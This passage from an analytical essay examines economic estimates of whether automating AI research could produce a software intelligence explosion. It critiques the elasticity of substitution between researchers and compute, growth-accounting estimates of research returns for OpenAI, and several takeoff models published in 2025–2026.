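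A hypothetical company with numbers close to the real ones shows why the estimates differ. Over a few years, its pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, its staff grows tenfold, and its research compute grows 3,800-fold. Compute per employee therefore rises 380-fold, which gives a σ of log 380 / log 10, or 2.58. Spending on research compute rises 38-fold relative to the wage bill. Compute takes a larger share of the budget even though it has become cheaper relative to labor, as happens with substitutes.

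Suppose the compute in its training runs has also grown 3,800-fold. The company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, but each costs 380 times as much relative to an employee's pay. Its spending has still shifted 38-fold towards research compute, but this time towards the input that became more expensive. That happens with complements, because the company can't easily replace the more expensive one. Both estimates use the same rise in compute's share of research spending, but they differ because compute became cheaper relative to pay while near-frontier experiments became more expensive.

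### A constant number of experiments

Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute. As a result, the supposedly scarce input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, is the same for every company and year in their data. They warn in a footnote that the experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much.

The algebra shows what is left. If K is T/3, training compute appears on both sides of the regression. Writing b for the coefficient that the regression finds on ln T, and moving the terms around, gives

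ln L = −σ ln(w/p) + (1 − b) ln T + constant

This explains headcount using prices and training compute. It contains no independent information about experiments, and σ is the percentage by which headcount falls when relative pay rises by 1% and training compute stays the same. An estimate of −0.10 means that headcount rose by about 0.1%, so it hardly responded. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per employee, compared with 86% with raw compute, but much of that improvement comes from using training compute to explain a quantity calculated from it.

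Headcount might not respond to prices for reasons unrelated to how research works. AI companies do not hire and fire according to this year's rental price of chips, and fast-growing companies tend to raise pay and add staff at the same time. Random errors in the pay data would also tend to weaken the measured effect of pay and push the estimate towards zero, which looks like perfect complementarity in this model.

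The model also implies that the coefficients on relative pay and training compute add up to 1. Whitfill and Wu estimate both without imposing this condition and report only the coefficient on relative pay. Imposing it on the invented company gives a σ of about 0.39, because experiments per employee fell to a tenth while their price relative to pay rose 380-fold. Labor and experiments are then still complements, though far from perfect ones.

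The result also depends on the assumption that the number of experiments stayed constant. The next table shows both versions for the invented company under other assumptions about how that number changed.

| Number of near-frontier experiments | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | 3.6 | 0 |
| Stays constant | 2.6 | 0.39 |
| Falls to a tenth | 1.6 | 0.78 |
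| Falls to 1/38 | 1 | 1 |

If the number of experiments shrank only slightly, as Davidson guessed, σ would be a little above 0.4. It would reach 1 only if the number of experiments collapsed. The evidence for complementarity would therefore hold even if the one-third ratio were quite inaccurate, but the estimate of σ near zero probably would not.

### What OpenAI spent on research compute

Epoch AI later examined the reports behind the one-third ratio. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and reported $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was amortized, or spread over several years. Assuming a two-year period, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute that year, which would make the ratio two-thirds. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how it separated training from research, so Epoch AI counted both in its $5 billion total for research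 and development.

A bigger problem is that Whitfill and Wu applied the ratio to the compute used for released models, but OpenAI's $3 billion for training evidently covered much more than that. Epoch estimates that the final training runs of released models cost about $500 million, which implies that OpenAI spent roughly nine times as much on the rest of its research and development compute. The one-third assumption implies that it spent a third as much on the rest as on those runs.

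A reader of the forum version had noticed the same problem. By Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, yet OpenAI had spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that if true research compute is always the same multiple of their figure, the error changes the constant in the regression but does not affect σ. This is correct, but it requires that the multiple did not change with relative prices, which moved steadily in one direction over the decade.

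Wu later co-wrote *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which gives evidence on how much the multiple varies. It uses the documents that two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI, so the remaining spending was about 3.4, 7.1 and 9.4 times the cost of the final runs, respectively.

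Company-specific constants would absorb these differences if they were permanent. But companies whose ratios differ almost threefold at about the same time probably haven't kept those ratios fixed for ten years. Denain and Wu suggest that the ratio might drift partly because a company behind the leaders can copy what works and spend less on experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai does not, and three uncertain estimates are not enough to test it properly. Their figures also measure dollars rather than computation. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the gap between the two in actual computation is probably smaller.

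### Other objections to the regressions

The method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, and another reader doubted that they do. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by about 1.5 and doubling its chips by about 1.18, which would justify spending about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. He put the actual ratio at about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that. Whitfill and Wu's best figures, for OpenAI in 2024, were $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a ratio of 0.7, which would still leave a gap of more than threefold. His guesses about output may be wrong. The gap may also arise because Anthropic got some of its compute through a partnership with Amazon, perhaps not at market prices, or because a fast-growing company may be limited by how quickly it can train new staff. The reply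 accepted that costs like these could bias the estimate of σ.

The pay data are another weak point. Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, which the reader thought were worth hundreds of times more than in 2017. If the invented company's true pay rose three times as much as the data show, its σ with raw compute falls from 2.6 to about 1.7. The regressions also treat all researchers as alike, so they can't show whether smarter or faster researchers would save more compute than additional ordinary ones.

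Whitfill and Wu tried to account for hidden causes by using local wages for skilled workers, which affect what an AI company has to pay but should not affect how its research works. The estimates barely changed. However, local wages and the size of training runs have both risen over time, so this check cannot easily separate the effect of prices from a common trend. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training compute explains much of the variation.

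They write that every variant they tried gave qualitatively similar answers, but in one check that calculated compute prices differently, σ with raw compute is 0.89, which makes labor and compute complements. The paper does not explain the change in method, but the same figure appeared in the discussion of their forum post. A reader had pointed out that better software lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, so research compute was getting cheaper faster than rental prices show. In reply, they assumed that software efficiency doubled every eight months, lowered the price of compute accordingly and got 0.89.

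That calculation seems incomplete. Better software both lowers the effective price of compute and increases a company's effective compute, but the equation adjusts only the price. For the invented company, an 80-fold improvement in software would make effective compute 800 times cheaper relative to pay. Combined with a 380-fold rise in compute per employee, this gives a σ of 0.89. But effective compute per employee would have risen about 30,000-fold, which gives a σ of about 1.5. Adjusting both quantities moves an estimate towards 1 but never past it. If the paper's table uses the same equation, correcting it would still leave labor and compute as substitutes in the raw-compute version, though less strongly than 2.58 suggests. The estimate for near-frontier experiments does not change, because better software makes experiments and frontier training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

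### Choosing between the two versions

In the forum post, Whitfill and Wu said that they would choose the version with near-frontier experiments if they had to pick one, and that compute could therefore be a major bottleneck. They argued that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but it changed σ a great deal. They conceded in a footnote that this logic was far from airtight. In the paper, they repeat the argument but also note that the raw-compute version has better data, and they don't favor either version.

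The paper's caution is justified, because the argument fails when research compute is a fixed third of training compute. If a company buys more research compute in some year than expected from prices, its training compute rises by the same proportion in the data. Adding training compute to the regression would then absorb much of the variation and lower the estimate of σ, even if the raw-compute version were true.

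Chan and colleagues interpret Whitfill and Wu's study to mean that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. This is slightly too strong, because the conclusion also requires that the number of near-frontier experiments has not fallen steeply, which Whitfill and Wu assumed but did not measure.

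### Growth accounting for OpenAI

Whitfill and Ho's newsletter took up the returns to research, r, which describe how quickly ideas run out. If software improves at a steady rate while research input grows, then ideas must be getting harder to find at just the pace needed to cancel out the extra input. In that case r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input:

r = g(software) / [s × g(compute) + (1 − s) × g(staff)]

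Here s is compute's share of research spending. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means multiplying by e^1.1, or about 3, each year. Ho and Whitfill used figures for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) | OpenAI's yearly compute spending |
| Growth of staff | 0.85 (2.3-fold a year) | OpenAI's headcount |
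| Compute's share, s | 0.67 | average of two estimates, 0.59 and 0.75 |
| Growth of software | 1.1 (3-fold a year) | estimates of training efficiency for language models |

Research input therefore grew at about 1.15, and r is about 0.96. This is the value before any discount for holding compute fixed.

The estimate of compute's share matters less at this stage than the growth rates, since both estimates give values of r between 0.93 and 0.99. The lower estimate, 0.59, comes from OpenAI's spending on salaries and research compute in 2024. The higher one counts only research staff but includes their stock and a wider range of research spending. Epoch AI later reported that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Threefold growth in compute raises r to about 1.08. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending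 grows fourfold a year, which gives an r of 0.91. If the original growth rate of 1.3 measures dollars, compute grew faster than that because chip prices fell, and r is lower still.

The rate of software progress is the least certain figure. In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho found estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold, r is about 2. Across the interval, r ranges from 0.6 to 3.4, so the loop could either fizzle quickly or explode.

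### Estimates from counts of papers

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using published papers as the measure of research input, as earlier studies had done. They counted papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) and language modeling, and compared the growth of each field with its software progress. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. Chan and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 1.07 to 3.2 for language models, which is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7, extend below 1.

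The estimates differ mainly because they measure research input differently. Growth in the number of papers does not directly measure the compute used to produce them, whereas OpenAI's research input includes compute, which grew almost fourfold a year. Dividing similar rates of software progress by a faster rate of input growth gives a lower r.

Paper counts have another weakness. For software, researchers usually have a single average growth rate rather than a yearly series. That can be enough to estimate r, but not the two exponents whose ratio it is: λ, the power to which Whitfill and Wu also raise research effort, and β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Across the three fields, Chan and colleagues calculate averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which is hard to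 believe when researchers duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill considered such values unrealistic and hoped that the ratio was more trustworthy than the separate exponents. Forecasts of how quickly progress would accelerate depend on the separate exponents, so they are less reliable than forecasts of whether it would accelerate at all.

### Ideas from outside the company

A count of language papers and a count of OpenAI's staff and chips both miss research done elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, which pass signals around layers of a neural network, and this idea owes much to computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that vision research, but counting every vision paper would be no better, since most have nothing to do with language models. Counting OpenAI's staff and chips is equally incomplete, because OpenAI draws on research by academics and competitors.

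Ho and Whitfill thought that counting outside research would probably raise r, because academic labor and compute grow more slowly than a leading company's. If half of OpenAI's effective research input had come from outside and grown at 0.3 a year, total input would have grown at about 0.73 instead of 1.15, and r would be about 1.5. They also noted that outside ideas may be less useful, since nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models. In a newsletter on how smaller laboratories keep up, Epoch AI argued that rich laboratories also borrow from others by reading academic papers and studying open models.

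The growth accounting also combines OpenAI's staff and compute, used as the research input, with a rate of software progress estimated for language models in general. It assumes that this progress was steady. If progress was accelerating, as it may have been once companies learned to train models to reason step by step, research input was more than making up for ideas becoming harder to find, and the formula understates r.

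### Software progress that depends on larger training runs

Some of what researchers measure as software progress may come from bigger training runs. In his 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho discusses experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10^15 operations of training compute, the modern transformer matched the LSTM with 6.3 times less compute. At 3 × 10^16 operations it needed 26 times less, and extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. Most of the saving came from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

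If researchers had discovered those two ideas and then only built larger models, software would still appear to progress rapidly, and conventional estimates would attribute the gains to research. Ho and Whitfill include the compute OpenAI spends on research but don't separately account for gains from larger training runs. If half of the measured software growth of 1.1 had come from scale, r would be about 0.48. Chan and colleagues also expect that rapid growth in compute has biased estimates of r upward.

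The experiments are small, though, and the figure of 20,000 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Ho also credited much recent progress to better training data, partly because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains from data might not need larger runs, although he could not rule out that they do. He concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought before he looked at the evidence, and he put the chance of reaching Davidson's threshold, five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, at about 15%.

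## When the feedback loop can outrun a fixed stock of compute

What the estimates of σ and r imply for the feedback loop depends on how each round of research changes the inputs to the next. Whitfill and Wu capture this by placing the CES formula inside a law of motion, an equation for how fast software improves:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, F is the CES function that turns research compute K and cognitive labor L into research effort, and θ sets the units. The exponent λ again discounts for duplicated work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a constant research effort improves software by the same percentage each year. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks as software improves, because ideas get harder to find, and if φ is above 1, it grows.

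Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can do all the research, so the number of researchers, L, depends on how much compute the laboratory has for running finished models (inference compute) and on the quality of its software, A. L therefore grows in proportion to A, while K stays fixed.

Suppose, for illustration, that φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7, and the weight on compute, which Whitfill and Wu write as γ, is two-thirds. At a constant research effort, doubling the quality of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^(0.5 − 1), or 0.71, so the next doubling takes 41% longer. An explosion requires the additional AI researchers to more than offset this slowdown.

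### How the elasticity changes the condition

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. Near the cap, another doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers but adds almost nothing to effort. From there, growth depends on φ alone and keeps accelerating only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 hard to believe, because progress would then explode even in a laboratory with a constant human staff and no automation.

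When σ is 1, research effort is K^γ L^(1−γ). In the example, doubling labor multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, and λ reduces this factor to 1.18. The growth rate falls to 0.71 × 1.18, or 0.83, of its previous value, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In general, the additional labor adds (1 − γ)λ to the exponent on A, and growth accelerates if φ + (1 − γ)λ is above 1.

When σ is above 1, labor can substitute for compute, and in the long run effort grows in proportion to labor. The weight on compute then drops out of the condition, which becomes φ + λ > 1. In the example, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so if the first takes a month, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight months in total.

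| σ | Research effort in the long run | Condition for an explosion | Left-hand side in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | stops at a ceiling | φ > 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | grows as A^(1−γ) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.73 |
| above 1 | grows as A | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 |

Progress may start to accelerate only after a large increase in cognitive labor. In the example, if σ is 2, progress slows until the laboratory has 25 times today's labor, then speeds up. If σ is 1.2, the speed-up requires more than 15,000 times today's labor, because compute's share of research effort shrinks only gradually as labor grows. Replacing each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times faster would immediately multiply labor by 900, which is past the first threshold but far short of the second.

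### The Cobb-Douglas discount

Forecasters usually work with r, which equals λ/(1 − φ). The condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as r > 1, and the Cobb-Douglas condition is the same as (1 − γ)r > 1. Someone who thinks σ is 1 can estimate r from years in which labor and compute both grew, then multiply it by labor's weight to account for a fixed stock of chips. In the example, this reduces r from 1.4 to 0.47.

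Ho and Whitfill put a weight of about two-thirds on compute. With that weight, the discount lowers their estimate of r for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.32, and their highest central estimate from paper counts from about 1.9 to about 0.6. Progress would accelerate only if the undiscounted r were above 3, and only the very top of their range for language models is that high.

Giving compute more weight in this calculation makes acceleration less likely in two ways. OpenAI's compute grew faster than its staff, so a higher weight raises the measured growth of research input, which lowers r. A higher weight also increases the discount, which lowers r further. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, the loop accelerates only if the weight on compute is below about 16%. If the weight is two-thirds, software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for the loop to accelerate. Ho's later 80% interval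 of twofold to 50-fold includes such rates, but his best guess of tenfold gives a discounted r of about 0.67 at that weight.

Forethought published a higher estimate of r in August 2025, from a simulation by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that also assumes σ = 1 and fixed compute for experiments. They adjusted the historical evidence for the shortage of compute and for AI researchers getting smarter over time, and arrived at a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. Growth accounting based on staff and chips leaves out the contribution of smarter researchers, which explains part of the gap. They put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%.

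Davidson and Houlden's model also limits how good software can get, at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated system, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. With a limit ten orders of magnitude away, acceleration would therefore end once software had improved about 50-fold. Progress could still be very fast, since they expect full automation to make software improve about eight times faster initially. They put the probability of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and of at least ten years at about 20%.

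### Software that makes experiments cheaper

When Whitfill and Wu posted an early version of their paper on a forum, Davidson replied that an explosion is plausible even if σ is below 1. More efficient software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, but it also lets the same chips run more experiments, because each experiment needs less computation. A then multiplies both inputs:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(A K_res, A K_inf)^λ

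K_res is research compute and K_inf is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output, whatever σ is, so even strong complements don't create a bottleneck when they grow at the same rate. Here both inputs grow in proportion to A, so research effort does too. Growth then accelerates if φ + λ is above 1, and in the example the sum is 1.2 at every value of σ.

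Davidson left out λ, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so his condition was φ > 0. If λ is 0.7, φ must exceed 0.3. Under either condition, an explosion no longer implies that human researchers could cause one by themselves.

Another reader expected efficiency to improve more slowly for experiments than for AI researchers, because experiments mostly involve training models, whereas AI researchers run on inference. Davidson agreed that the rates could differ and wrote a separate equation for each kind of efficiency, each with its own φ. Whitfill then worked out when the two equations together lead to explosive progress. If σ is below 1, the efficiency that grows more slowly determines the rate of progress, so both values of φ must be above 1 − λ, unless the φ for cognitive labor is above 1, in which case progress explodes anyway. If σ is above 1, only one value of φ has to be above 1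 − λ.

Suppose φ is 0.5 for cognitive labor, as before, but only 0.2 for experiments. Adding λ gives 1.2 and 0.9, so there is no explosion if σ is below 1. But progress would slow very gradually, with each doubling of experimental efficiency eventually taking about 7% longer than the last. If the first of these doublings took a month, experimental efficiency would still rise about 500-fold within a year.

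Whitfill said the exchange had changed his view. In this framework, complementarity matters only if some kinds of efficiency can explode and others can't, and he thought it fairly reasonable to assume that the same improvements help both kinds.

The reply helps the case for an explosion less than it seems to, because it also changes how past data should be interpreted. Better software was already reducing the compute that laboratories needed for each experiment during the years from which researchers estimate r. If researchers leave this out, they attribute the compute savings to φ. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a true φ of 0.03 would look like 0.5, because the savings add 0.7 × 2/3, or 0.47. Including the savings explicitly in the formula then gives 0.03 + 0.7, or 0.73, exactly as before.

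If σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), Davidson's reply adds nothing to a forecast based on past growth rates. If σ is below 1, the reply matters a great deal because compute no longer puts a fixed ceiling on effort, but the loop still has to meet about the same standard as when σ is 1. Counting the drop in compute per experiment as additional research input lowers Ho and Whitfill's r for OpenAI from 0.96 to about 0.58, which is too low for an explosion even without a discount.

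### Experiments that have to track the frontier

Running experiments with less compute does not help if a laboratory needs near-frontier experiments. Better software raises effective research compute and effective training compute equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same while AI labor grows, and the conditions in the table apply again. In the example, an explosion then requires σ above 1, and Whitfill and Wu's estimate for near-frontier experiments was close to zero.

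A laboratory could escape the compute bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a factor x, which is 100 if an informative run needs 1% of the frontier run's compute and 1,000 if it needs 0.1%. They note that x has no effect on the conditions if it is constant, as it would be if AI researchers were no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. If AI researchers keep getting better at this, x grows. With σ below 1, the example produces an explosion only if informative experiments shrink, relative to the frontier, more than fivefold for every tenfold improvement in software, so a single large improvement in extrapolation would not be enough.

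Whitfill also raised the possibility that a laboratory could freeze the frontier, keeping its largest model at the same level of capability and using better software to train it with less and less compute. Davidson agreed that this would work for a while. If software improved 100-fold, a laboratory that could once run 1,000 near-frontier experiments could run 100,000, and the condition would again be φ + λ > 1. Whitfill said that he needed to think about it more.

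If a laboratory keeps the frontier frozen, efficiency grows explosively, but its best model becomes no more capable. Davidson suggested that a laboratory could continue this way for some time, then use its enormous workforce to develop superintelligence or train its very efficient algorithms with far more compute. Once it returned to larger models, it would again be limited to 1,000 near-frontier experiments and the old ceiling on research effort. It would still gain a lot, because one training run on the original amount of compute would now have 100 times the effective compute.

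Freezing the frontier would work only if algorithms developed at one scale remain useful at larger ones. Josephson reported that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a laboratory with a frozen frontier would mostly find improvements that help less at large scale.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. If hardware is fixed so that T is 100, capability is 1,000 when A is 10, and doubling A doubles it. Once A reaches 100, capability stays at 10,000, even if the algorithms keep improving explosively.

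They also suggest that this problem may be smaller than history implies. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were making their runs larger. An AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, much as firms turned to saving fuel after the oil shocks. Academic researchers already do this to some extent, but nobody knows how many algorithms of this kind exist.

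### Research that has to happen in sequence

All these conditions assume that enough research effort can make progress arbitrarily fast. With λ at 0.7, a million times the effort makes software improve about 16,000 times faster, so a doubling that now takes six months would take about 17 minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, considers this kind of extrapolation implausible. He argues that no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to devise, install and test changes over several rounds.

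In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or what he calls parallelization technology. These are the tools that let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. He thinks such tools have usually improved fast enough that a lack of researchers was the more important limit. Full automation could make the tools the more important limit by increasing the number of researchers very quickly.

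AI research faces this limit for two reasons. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily shorten each run. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. AI researchers would be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

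What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the tools improve.

| Parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| at least as fast as research inputs | the usual conditions for an explosion apply |
| more slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technology it serves | progress explodes, but more slowly |
| only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | growth may be faster than before, but does not keep accelerating |

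The last two outcomes are easiest to understand if the tools cap how much software can improve in a month. If the cap doubles whenever software doubles, each doubling takes as long as the last. Doublings get shorter only if the cap rises faster than software does.

An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model. He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he doesn't estimate how quickly parallelization technology improves, a question he says researchers have barely studied. His argument gives more reason to doubt forecasts of when an explosion would happen than to expect that it won't.

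The length of training runs would limit even a laboratory with plenty of chips, but better software can shorten them. If a training run takes three months and software becomes ten times more efficient, the laboratory could train an equally capable model in about nine days, provided the chips can still share the work well. It would then have to give up the more capable model it could have trained in three months. Forethought's simulation has a variant in which laboratories use part of their software progress to shorten training runs. With this variant, Davidson and Houlden still reached their main conclusion that average progress over a year could easily be more than three times faster than before and might be more than ten times faster, but would not be thirty times faster without a major change in how AI works.

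### Experiment compute in the models of 2026

The 2026 forum post that criticised the CES formula as static argued that the most important unknown is probably how much each new idea makes AI researchers more effective. No other field offers a historical comparison, because discoveries elsewhere do not automatically improve the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues build their model around a similar quantity, which is how much a small improvement in algorithms speeds up further improvement, counting every route. They do not choose a value of σ, since they think nobody understands well enough how human researchers, AI systems and experiments combine. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1%.

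In this model, a shortage of experiments would weaken the link between more capable AI and faster research. But measuring that link today gives little indication of how soon it will weaken.

Their rough calibration assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both been growing threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. Doubling software efficiency must then at least double research effort for progress to accelerate. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

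Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, the score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times more productive, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, but that the gain per point is growing. They conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain itself but might be able to soon.

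The gap widens when the staff's estimates of their own productivity are converted into research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that research as a whole speeds up less than labor productivity, because labor is only one of its inputs. If compute has a weight of two-thirds in a Cobb-Douglas model, making labor four times more productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. That works out to about 3% per point, a fifth of what the condition requires.

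Whitfill and Cunningham summarised the paper in a note for METR, the AI evaluation organisation where they work. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of experiments, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Both this calibration and Tadepalli's October 2026 paper allow for AI that can do only part of a researcher's job. Whitfill had earlier sketched a simple version in the forum thread. If AI can do a share f of the research tasks and the tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, fλ replaces λ in the explosion condition. In the example with σ above 1, AI would have to do at least 71% of the tasks. Tadepalli's model treats the tasks as complements, and its σ describes substitution between tasks, not between researchers and experiments.

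In his model, an explosion requires progress in both capability, which lets AI do more of the tasks, and efficiency, which lets the same chips supply more AI labor. Without enough progress in efficiency, a fixed supply of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates an r of 3.45 for capability, based on the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete. For efficiency, he estimates 1.07 by dividing software growth of 0.92 a year by laboratory staff growth of 0.86. Both figures are very uncertain. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower r in 80%. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

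His efficiency figure combines four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. The lowest, 0.09 a year, counts only improvements that do not depend on larger training runs. These arguably matter most when the stock of chips is fixed, and using that estimate alone would put r at about 0.1.

Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. This also raises his estimate of r, because laboratories' compute was growing even faster than their staff. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for research input, which includes compute, his r for efficiency would be 0.8 instead of 1.07. Dividing 0.8 by three to allow for a fixed stock of chips would leave about 0.27.

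## Researchers' judgments, experiments and the laboratories' own measurements

The CES formula gives a maximum speed of software progress for a given ρ, and it can also be used in reverse. Davidson considered a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, which rules out ρ below −0.3 if labor and compute have equal weights. He had milder doubts about a maximum below 30 times, which count against ρ below −0.2. Most economic estimates of ρ are lower than that, so he took them to be wrong for AI research. His note for Forethought listed ways to use abundant labor but gave no figure for any of them, and he said the subject could fill a separate post.

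### Adding up the gains

Other forecasters did attach figures to a very similar list. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how much two kinds of AI system would speed up software progress with almost no growth in compute. A "superhuman coder" matches the best human programmers and works much faster, but people still make most decisions about what to test. A "superhuman AI researcher" does the whole job as well as the best human, 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers.

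| Source of the speed-up | From superhuman coders | Further gain from superhuman researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Giving all the chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Fewer bugs, earlier stopping, less idle time | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| More thought about what to test | | 2 to 8 |
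| Better judgment about what to test | | 1.5 to 5 |
| Shared blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined speed-up over a company without AI | 5.8 | 417 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that 417 was too high. Two other methods, both based on surveys, gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. There was a similar gap in the estimates of the five researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024. Their guesses for separate improvements multiplied to about 14, but their direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5. Separate gains overlap. Stopping a run early, for example, saves less if the run was already small. A list like Davidson's can therefore make a high maximum speed look better supported than it is.

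The reduced figure of 25 is only for a limited AI workforce no more able than the best people. For AI that far surpasses people at every cognitive task, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a speed-up of 2,000. The CES formula with equal weights allows that only if ρ is above −0.09. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

A sceptic who takes up Davidson's suggestion and defends a low maximum speed must claim that bugs, idle chips, oversized runs and badly chosen experiments together slow today's laboratories by less than about a factor of five. This is easiest to defend for the choice of experiments, because better judgment would save little compute if nobody, however clever, could tell which ideas will work without trying them. Good researchers' skill at picking the right experiment casts doubt on the strongest form of this argument,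 but nobody knows how far such judgment could improve beyond that of the best people.

### Eight researchers on the value of talent

Davidson supported his view with Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight researchers, which was unpublished at the time. The published version is weaker evidence against a low ceiling than the survey first appeared to be. It asked researchers to compare a company where everyone is as good as its best researcher with one where everyone is as good as its median researcher, and the median answer was a factor of 6.25. Real companies already employ their best people, so they would gain less. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that moving from the present mix to a staff of the best would capture half of the gain, a factor of about 2.5, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 5.

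A ceiling of five times today's pace is compatible with a gain of 2.5, but it leaves room for only one more doubling from everything else, including millions of extra researchers, faster thinking and abilities beyond any human's. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, the best researchers would have to be worth about 12 times as much labor as the present staff to produce that gain, compared with about 6 times in the Cobb-Douglas case. The survey is therefore some evidence against a low ceiling, though it does not refute one.

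The eight respondents were friends of the forecasters and current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even if they had been a random sample, the median for all such researchers could plausibly lie anywhere between the second-lowest and second-highest answers. Since nobody has seen a company of the kind described, a larger sample would only measure opinion more precisely. The survey is decent evidence that people inside these companies believe talent varies a great deal. Respondents thought that experiment selection alone, the skill that could get more information from each chip, accounted for a factor of 3.25.

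### What researchers say about compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland also collected estimates of how the pace of research would change with more or less compute and the same people, which bears more directly on σ. In an online poll with 185 responses, the median estimate for ten times the compute was in the upper part of the range from 1.2 to 2 times the current pace. Six AI safety researchers gave medians of 1.18 times the current pace with ten times the compute and 0.6 times with a tenth of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 for researchers at leading companies, whose work uses more compute.

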